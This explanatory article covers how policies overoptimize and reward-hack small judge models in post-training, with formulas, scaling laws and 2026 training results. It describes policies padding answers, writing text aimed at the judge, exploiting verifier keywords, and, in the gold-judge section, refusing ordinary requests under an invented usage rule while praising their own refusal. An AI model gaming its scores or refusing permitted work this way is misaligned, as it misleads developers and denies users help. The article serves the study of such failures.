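# How small judge models get exploited when policies are optimized hard against them

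## What a small judge is and how a model is trained against it

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then shape how it answers people, in a stage called post-training. In much of post-training, the model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. A judge is another model, whose verdicts on the policy's answers provide the scores. A small judge has up to about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and often fewer than 1 billion. Every judge makes mistakes, and a policy that trains against one for long enough learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers the judge overrates.

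Some tasks need no judge, because a program can run code against tests or compare the result of a calculation with the known answer. Essays and advice can't be checked this way, so training on them still depends on a learned judge (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*). Training requires far too many verdicts for human raters to supply. The longest runs in that study took 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, which comes to at least 1.2 million verdicts for a single policy. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people label a limited number of comparisons, a model learns to predict their choices, and that model then judges in their place. Lambert (2025) covers the method at textbook length in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

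The judge has to run at least once for every answer, so its size affects how much computing time training takes. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy against several judges that graded science answers criterion by criterion. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts needed 24.98 hours of judging time, while a 1.7-billion-parameter judge needed 2.33. Part of that gap comes from method, because the smaller judge was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal state without generating any text. Total training time fell less, from about 11.2 hours to 8.9, because the judge calls ran in parallel.

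Small judges are less reliable than large ones. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) asked 13 general-purpose models of up to 8 billion parameters to pick the best of four answers on RewardBench 2, a standard test for judges. The models averaged between 17 and 21 percent, depending on how the researchers posed the question, which is below the 25 percent expected from guessing. None of these models had been specially trained to judge, and such training helps a great deal. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with a much stronger model on 79.8 percent of pairs before fine-tuning and 90.0 percent after it, though their test was different from RewardBench 2 and probably easier. Developers who can afford a large judge sometimes use one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, describes post-training at NVIDIA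 with a judge of 235 billion parameters.

### Pointwise judges, pairwise rankers and verifiers

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time. Liu and colleagues' main judges scored each answer with a whole number from 0 to 9, and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Xie and colleagues' judges were also pointwise, but they used a rubric of six to eleven criteria per question and added up the weighted results.

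A pairwise ranker takes two answers to the same prompt and predicts which is better. PairRanker, introduced in *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), is an early small example. It processes the prompt and both answers as a single sequence, so the network can attend to differences between the answers. Jiang and colleagues argued that scoring each answer separately misses these differences when both are fairly good. A drawback of processing them together is that the ranker's verdict may depend on which answer comes first. To reduce this effect, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training.

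A verifier decides whether an answer is correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual reward, which is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. A fixed rule can check a numerical answer. When a correct answer can be worded in many ways, the verifier is often a small language model, which can make the same kinds of mistakes as a judge.

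Most judges of the first two kinds learn from preference labels, that is, from records of which of two answers a person or a stronger model chose. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into odds. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The predicted probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training minimizes −log P(chosen beats rejected) over the labelled pairs. If the network scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13 and the network hardly changes. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the update to raise that answer's score and lower the other's is roughly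 seven times as strong. The network gets no information about why the labeller preferred an answer. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, adding points for length lowers the loss, so the network will probably learn to do that.

A judge trained this way learns from pairs but can score a single answer when in use, which makes it pointwise. A true pairwise ranker computes the score difference from both answers at once, so it can produce cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that no set of single scores can represent such a cycle. The cycles a ranker produces may reflect real preferences or its own inconsistency.

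### Three ways of optimizing against a judge

All three methods below move the policy away from its starting point, and researchers measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, one samples answers from the trained policy, takes for each answer the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, and averages. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the objective, so that the policy maximizes

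(average reward) − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy),

where β sets how costly it is to drift.

Best-of-n is the simplest method and changes no parameters. The policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest judge score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculated the resulting KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.64 for n = 4, about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so each further unit of divergence requires nearly three times as many samples. They also found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress, and warn against using KL to compare methods.

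Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate scoring step during the updates. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to the objective with the KL penalty. In that solution, the best policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), up to a constant. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio of the answer's new to its old probability, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. This constant cancels when the expression is substituted into the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving a loss that raises the log-ratio of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one.

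In iterative DPO, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, the judge picks a better and a worse one, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs. The updated policy then writes the answers for the next round. A single round can only pass on the judge's preferences that show up among the answers already written. In each later round, the answers come from a policy that has already moved toward the judge's preferences, so the optimization pressure accumulates.

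Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement-learning method in most of the recent experiments. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, often eight, and the judge gives each a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a cap limits how far any single update can go. The KL penalty, if there is one, is a separate term. Liu and colleagues set it to zero because it did not improve their results.

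### Four answers and a preference for length

GRPO requires a numerical reward for each answer, but a pairwise ranker only picks the better of two answers. The usual solution is to compare each answer with every other in its group and use its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, as its reward. In an example group of four answers to one prompt, A is correct and direct, B is correct but repeats itself, C contains one error, and D contains several. The table gives their rewards from an accurate judge and from one that always picks the longer answer.

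| Answer | Words | Win rate, accurate judge | Advantage | Win rate, length-favouring judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 1 | +1.34 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| B | 180 | 2/3 | +0.45 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | 90 | 1/3 | −0.45 | 0 | −1.34 |
| D | 350 | 0 | −1.34 | 1 | +1.34 |

Under the second judge, training makes the worst answer more likely and the best one less likely. That judge is exaggerated, since it gets only two of the six comparisons right, but a milder one also does harm. Suppose the judge follows length only between A and B, which are close in quality, and gets the other five comparisons right. B then gets the advantage of +1.34, and A drops to +0.45. Random errors of this size would largely cancel over thousands of prompts, but a consistent preference for length pushes training in the same direction on every prompt.

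Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. As long as the verdicts form a clean ranking, four nearly identical answers get the same spread of advantages as four very different ones, and training fully reinforces whatever trait breaks the ties. The same can happen with pointwise scores. If a judge gives three answers 8.9 and the fourth 9.0, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, more than the clear winner in the table. A drift toward longer answers can also come from the optimization itself rather than the judge. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the discovery of such a bias led to a corrected variant, Dr. GRPO.

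Win rates within a group always average one half, however good or bad the answers are, so the training reward cannot be used to tell whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked their pairwise runs by comparing the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly with group size. A group of n answers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used groups of eight and a judge with 72 billion parameters. Training took 11.48 hours on average with pointwise rewards and 88.59 hours with all 28 comparisons. Judging each pair in both orders, a common guard against order effects, doubles the number of calls.

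Several teams have tried to reduce the number of comparisons. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes picking a random answer as a pivot and comparing the others only with it, which takes 14 calls for eight answers when each pair is judged in both orders. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) arranges the answers in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 8 comparisons. Yang and colleagues ran repeated knockout tournaments of 7 calls each. These methods make pairwise training practical, but an answer's reward then depends more on which other answers it happens to be compared with.

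### Overoptimization and the gold judge

When a policy is trained too long against an imperfect judge, the judge's score keeps rising while real quality improves for a time and then falls. Gao and colleagues named this overoptimization. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the judge's score even on new prompts, but a higher score no longer means the output is closer to what the developers wanted.

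Reward hacking is a related, looser term for earning reward in a way the designers would not endorse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also cites a stricter definition by Skalse and others, under which optimizing the imperfect reward must lower expected performance on the true one. The looser sense is more useful for describing training runs because it includes cases where a policy pads its answers for extra reward while their content is still improving, before overoptimization has set in.

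Developers usually choose a judge by its static accuracy, which is how often it agrees with reference labels on a fixed set of test answers. Those answers come from models that never trained against this judge, so they may contain few examples of the flaws that training against it will produce. Static accuracy is a reasonable way to rule out very bad judges but a poor guide to which of two decent judges will hold up in training. In both Xie's and Liu's training runs, judges with similar or higher static accuracy sometimes produced clearly worse policies.

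Detecting overoptimization requires a measure of real quality throughout training, and human ratings at every stage cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead used a larger model in place of human raters. This "gold" judge, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained small judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimized policies against the small judges, and scored the results with the gold judge, keeping its scores out of the reward. The gap between the small judge's score and the gold judge's score shows how far the policy has exploited the small judge. Liu and colleagues used the same design on a larger scale, with a gold judge of about 120 billion parameters and small judges of 1.7 to 14 billion.

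The main weakness of this design is that the gold judge is also a model, and a policy can fool it. In some of the runs by Liu and colleagues, the gold score climbed very high, and the researchers found out why only by reading the answers. The policy was refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented usage rule that forbade them, and adding a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against manipulation, and several rounds of stricter wording did not help. The policy's rewards had come only from a small judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning, never from the gold judge itself. A small judge trained this way can presumably inherit the gold judge's blind spots.

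A gold score that falls while the small judge's score rises is therefore fairly strong evidence of overoptimization, but a gold score that keeps rising is weaker evidence that the policy is sound. Some teams also use human raters. Xie and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as their gold judge, ran a blind comparison of answers from the trained and untrained policies on 100 questions. The human raters preferred the trained policy on 72 questions, and GPT-4o preferred it on 80. This is somewhat reassuring, though the raters were members of the research team.

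## Simulations of how much optimization a small judge can withstand

The gold-judge design of Gao and colleagues lets researchers measure how far they can optimize against a small judge before quality starts to fall, and later simulations mostly copy it. The original 2022 study and the main follow-up, from September 2026, used pointwise judges and did not test pairwise rankers.

### Judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters

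The gold judge in the 2022 experiments was a reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train language models on human preferences. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as the better one, so the labels contained no random noise. To compare judge sizes, Gao and colleagues trained each small judge on 90,000 of the 100,000 labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized against each judge with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and one unit equalled one standard deviation.

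Policies optimized against larger judges reached higher gold scores and could be optimized further before quality fell. The trend was smooth enough for the researchers to predict the peak gold score from a judge's parameter count. They left out two judges with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance.

More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size stayed close to guessing. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. A judge that guesses has a loss of 0.693 on the test pairs. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons.

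The simulations also provided weak evidence that two judges with the same test loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. This seems to conflict with the later training runs, in which static accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a judge withstood optimization. A likely reason is that the 2022 judges all shared one design and differed only in size and data, while the later ones also differed in how they reached a verdict.

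The size of the policy made little difference to where the gold score peaked. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. That comparison covers only two policies, and Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that larger policies peaked earlier under some modern language-model judges. Adding a KL penalty made the policy stop drifting sooner but did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so stopping the training early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

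### The fitted laws and their peaks

The main product of the 2022 study is a pair of formulas for the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold score. Then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Their values depend on the judge and the optimization method. For best-of-n, both changed smoothly with the size of the judge. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted judges of all sizes, while β fell as judges grew.

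The best-of-n law has the better support. The researchers chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They picked the reinforcement-learning law from several candidates because it fitted and extrapolated best, but it can't hold at the very start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The best-of-n gain peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the position of the peak, as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

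An example with made-up coefficients shows how this affects a developer's choice of n. Two judges both have α = 1, but the stronger has β = 0.25 and the weaker has β = 0.5. The gain peaks at 1 when d = 2 for the stronger judge, and at 0.5 when d = 1 for the weaker one. The KL divergences at those peaks are 4 and 1, which correspond to about 147 and about 6 samples under the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

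| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain, stronger judge | Gain, weaker judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

With four samples, the two judges look fairly similar, so a test with so few samples would reveal little about how they behave under heavier optimization. With 147 samples, the best number for the stronger judge, the weaker judge has lost its entire gain. The stronger judge is also less sensitive to oversampling, since going from 147 samples to 1,000 reduces its gain by only 0.05.

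In reinforcement learning, the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a slightly better judge can move the peak much further out. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5, or from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20. For comparison, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) mentions that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of around 10 before true quality began to fall.

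The conversion to n uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula gives an upper limit on the divergence and is close to exact only when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice. If a prompt has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, however many samples one draws. The formula is probably fine for essays but can be far off for one-word answers.

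A bigger practical difficulty is that estimating α and β requires gold scores. The small judge's own scores cannot replace them, and Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for how those scores grow.

The rise and fall also appears with other small judges. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a judge built on the small language model DeBERTa agreed with its gold judge on 85.7 percent of pairs. The score it gave kept climbing during training, while several gold-score curves peaked and then flattened or fell. A larger DeBERTa judge agreed with the gold judge on 95.2 percent of pairs, which left little error for a policy to exploit.

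### How the peak grows with training data

The 2022 study described the effect of judge size much more cleanly than the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) focused on data. It used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and small judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. The researchers trained the small judges on amounts of data ranging from 600 comparisons, drawn from two prompts, to all 300,000. They then ran best-of-n with each judge on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the largest gain in gold score at any n.

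These peak gains closely followed

peak gain = a + b√(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the judge. For the 0.6-billion judge, the formula accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation among ten trained judges. A version with log M in place of its square root did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root had a statistically significant advantage for the two larger judges with noise-free labels. Growth in proportion to M or to √M fitted far worse in every setting. It is safe to conclude that the peak rises very slowly with data, but the exact form is less certain.

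Returns diminish quickly under this law. Half of the gain from increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000. A second gain of the same size would require about 1.2 billion comparisons, if the law held that far.

Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a simple selection problem. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N random answers then lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the labels can't guide anyone to something better than the best of those 2M. Separately, a policy limited to a KL divergence of K can't gain more than σ√(2K). The achievable gain is at most

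σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The practical advice is to let the divergence budget grow in proportion to log M. A smaller budget wastes some of what the judge has learned, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Real gold scores did not follow a normal distribution in the four prompts the researchers examined, so the good fit doesn't seem to depend on that assumption.

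This 2026 law is easy to confuse with the 2022 laws, which also contain square roots and logarithms. The 2022 laws describe how quality rises and then falls as d, the amount of optimization against a fixed judge, increases. The 2026 law describes how the peak of that curve, α²/4β in the 2022 notation, rises with M, the amount of data used to train the judge. Its theory gives an upper limit on the quality anyone could achieve with the comparisons, but doesn't predict how far quality drops when a policy is optimized past a real judge's peak.

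The law held reasonably well when random noise changed about a third of the labels. It also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the 8,192 sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. However, they trained no policy, so every answer came from the starting model.

### Why high scores attract errors

We can treat a judge's score as the true quality of an answer plus an error. The answer with the highest score is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that best-of-n is subject to the same effect.

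Suppose that quality and error are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 10 answers then has an average score of about 2.2, half of it quality and half luck. The best of 1,000 scores about 4.6, again half and half. The overestimate has doubled, but so has the quality. In general, the share of a higher score that reflects real quality is

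variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Errors of this kind make optimization less efficient, but they never make quality fall as the score rises. The gold scores in the 2022 experiments did fall, so these errors can't be the full explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the judge's errors on answers unlike any it had trained on. For instance, a judge that has learned to reward length may keep rewarding it far past the point where extra length helps. They interpret α as reflecting the first kind of error and β the second, which is plausible, but they did not test this directly.

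The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts, and results for a single prompt are messier. In one of their examples, the prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, and the judge had 12 million parameters. Its top choice from 10 samples was the correct answer, a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice from 100 was a passage about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold judge scored at −0.34.

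Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score without improving its answers if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the policy only has to write the wildly overrated answers slightly more often. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality can grow without limit as developers relax the penalty.

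They then sampled scores from judges with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters and found mostly light tails. This is only partly reassuring, because the favourable result also requires independence, which they say probably fails in practice. For example, a judge that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) showed that, under fairly general conditions, true quality under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Besides rising and then falling, it can therefore improve steadily, decline from the start, or fall first and recover later. The result depends on how the judge's errors relate to the answers it ranks highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that adds the same amount to every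 score. All its scores are wrong, but it does no harm because it still ranks the answers correctly.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

Harmless errors are easiest to separate from dangerous ones in verifiers, because their verdicts are either right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if, among equally correct answers, it doesn't depend on the prompt or the wording, and systematic if it depends on a property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error, which becomes exploitable once the policy produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

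Random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. If a verifier accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so the difference is 0.8 instead of 1. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites experiments in which randomly flipping up to 15 percent of rewards did little damage.

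Systematic errors in a verifier can ruin a training run. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested verifiers that accepted wrong answers containing a particular keyword. When the keyword always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80 percent of the time, training slowed badly, and one run started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the policy no longer exploited the keyword and learned almost normally, plausibly because a trick that works half the time earns less reward than honest answers once the policy gets more than half of the problems right.

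Random errors can still harm training, though. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers grew, with measurable losses at 20 to 30 percent. The results may differ because the errors were random in different ways. In the experiments that found less harm, the errors changed on every pass through the data, while a wrong reference answer stays wrong each time its prompt comes up, so the policy can learn it.

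A person who labels a pair carelessly makes a random mistake, but a judge trained on that mistake may learn a consistent error that affects how it scores similar answers, and a policy can find that error. This would explain why noisy labels do harm even when they favour no particular kind of answer. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15 percent label noise to the training data of 1.1-billion-parameter judges lowered the gold scores of every training method tested.

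### What simulated preferences leave out

Unlike a gold judge, people disagree with each other and with themselves. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that this inconsistency affects what happens under optimization. The researchers trained judges on labels from crowdworkers and, separately, on labels from GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human labellers about as often as another person did (65 percent against 66). With the human labels, quality rose and then fell under optimization, as in the 2022 simulations. With the GPT-4 labels, quality did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the results with people. The fall returned when the researchers used 13 different simulated labellers and flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

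Perfectly consistent labels, like those in the 2022 simulation, can therefore make a judge look more resistant to optimization than it would be after training on human labels. With a judge trained on 90,000 human comparisons, the policy's true quality might well peak earlier than the fitted laws suggest. Human raters have also observed the decline that follows the peak. In the *Behavior-Supported Regularization* experiments, they found that plain PPO had improved the policy after 79 steps but made it much worse by step 158, while the judge's score rose throughout.

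The choice of gold judge also matters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers make it much larger than the small judges to simulate how human preferences are too complex for any network to capture fully. But in the 2022 study the gold judge and the small judges were all GPT-3 models, and errors they share don't show up as a gap between their scores. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 samples was an answer about potholes, which the gold judge scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer.

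A policy could exploit even a judge that agreed perfectly with human labellers, because labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. A simulation that treats the gold score as the truth can't detect when a policy exploits these mistakes.

Some researchers avoid the gold judge by using existing ratings. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) takes 1,600 summaries with human ratings, gives more weight to those a judge scores highly, and calculates how much the average human rating improves. This measures the benefit to people directly, but only for mild optimization, since nobody has rated the strange answers a heavily optimized policy would write.

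The 2022 policies were also too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down once policies could do so.

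## Training runs against judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters

By 2026, fairly small policies could learn to manipulate their judges. Liu and colleagues trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against small judges, mostly for up to about 1,200 steps, and some of the policies wrote text aimed at the judge instead of the user. The study keeps the gold-judge design of Gao and colleagues, but all its policies and judges are modern, post-trained chat models. It mainly compares judges that give a verdict immediately with reasoning judges, which write out their thinking first.

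### How the judges learned to score

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose reasoning can be inspected. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these scores to fine-tune small judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They avoided a Qwen3 model as the gold judge because it might have been biased toward models from its own family. The scored answers came from a pool of other models, so the judges were not trained on any of the policies' output.

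The judges without reasoning learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges were first distilled from the gold judge, learning to imitate its written reasoning and scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scoring close to the gold judge. An error of 2 points received a reward of 0.95, an error of 8 points received 0.21, and a malformed verdict received −1. This second stage mainly reduced the share of malformed verdicts, from between 5 and 10 percent to under 1 percent. Because of the cost, the largest reasoning judge had only 8 billion parameters.

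The researchers then measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 test examples using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Before fine-tuning, the three larger models scored between 42 and 54, and the smallest scored below 10. After fine-tuning, judges of every size scored between 83 and 89. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, slightly below the 87.0 of the same-size judge without reasoning, so static agreement alone would have given a developer no reason to choose the reasoning judge.

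The policies were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They were trained with GRPO on prompts that had not been used to train the judges, and the gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts at various points in training. A full run took about 120 hours on 32 GPUs, and a reasoning judge needed another 32 to keep up with the policy.

### Judges that answer without reasoning

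All twelve combinations of four judge sizes and three policies ended in severe reward hacking. On held-out prompts, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they had trained against, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges generally delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, as the scaling laws from the simulations would suggest, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge, about eight times the size of the smallest, did not prevent the collapse.

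A KL penalty didn't help either. Liu and colleagues tried four weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, and the policy hacked the judge at every setting.

They also gave the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold judge, but all three policies still hacked it. The rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for the original model and from 87.8 to 89.7 for the fine-tuned judge, the highest figure for any judge in the study.

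In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this can happen. The judge may credit an answer with meeting a criterion that stronger judges say it doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. A better judge is not enough to fix an incomplete rubric. They found that even strong judges with rubrics favoured answers that judges without rubrics rated worse overall. Liu and colleagues did not separate these causes, so their result doesn't show whether better rubrics would have helped.

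Larger judges also do better in mathematics, where a program can check the answers and no gold judge is needed. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. The judges were off-the-shelf chat models that saw no reference answer and did no reasoning before saying whether a solution was correct. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 percent of correct answers at the start. With the smaller policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 45 percent of wrong answers at the start and 99 percent after 100 to 150 steps. The share rose from 27 to 86 percent for the 3-billion version and from 16 to 47 percent for the 7-billion version.

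Judge size mattered less across model families. In the same test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge ended at 76 percent, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge ended at 89 percent, slightly worse than the 3-billion Qwen2.5 judge. Developers can't assume that judges of the same size from different families will hold up equally well.

These policies didn't go through the usual early phase of real improvement. Average accuracy on held-out problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points under any judge, and it fell from 33 percent to 2 percent under the weakest. When Wang rewarded actual correctness instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge was responsible for that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with that reward.

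### Judges that reason before scoring

All three policies trained against the distilled reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters again earned almost the highest possible scores from their judges. This time their gold scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Policies trained against the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a higher peak gold score than those trained against the 1.7-billion judge without reasoning. Their gold scores still fell afterwards, but by less. When the original Qwen3-4B model was used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, it soon gave its policies higher scores, but their gold scores improved only slightly.

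Distillation was essential. Liu and colleagues trained two more reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, to match the gold judge's scores but without training on its reasoning. Policies hacked them much as they had hacked the judges without reasoning. At 4 billion parameters, the judges with and without distillation differed by only 0.8 points in static agreement.

The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. The researchers had the gold judge reason at low, medium and high effort, and distilled each version into an 8-billion-parameter judge. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens (words or pieces of words), respectively, before their verdicts. Policies trained on the low-effort judge earned high scores from it fastest and showed more severe reward hacking. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, though on average not as strong as the high-effort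 judge's. The low-effort judge had about 125,000 training examples and the others about 165,000, which may account for part of its weakness.

The table sorts all the fine-tuned pointwise judges by static agreement.

| Judge | Static agreement | Gold score late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, distilled, long reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |
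| 8B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 4B, no reasoning | 87.0 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 8B, distilled, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed, best for the Qwen2.5 policy |
| 4B, distilled, long reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 1.7B, distilled, long reasoning | 85.5 | Declined from its peak |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Collapsed |
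| 1.7B, no reasoning | 83.5 | Collapsed |
| 8B, distilled, short reasoning | 79.9 | Declined severely |

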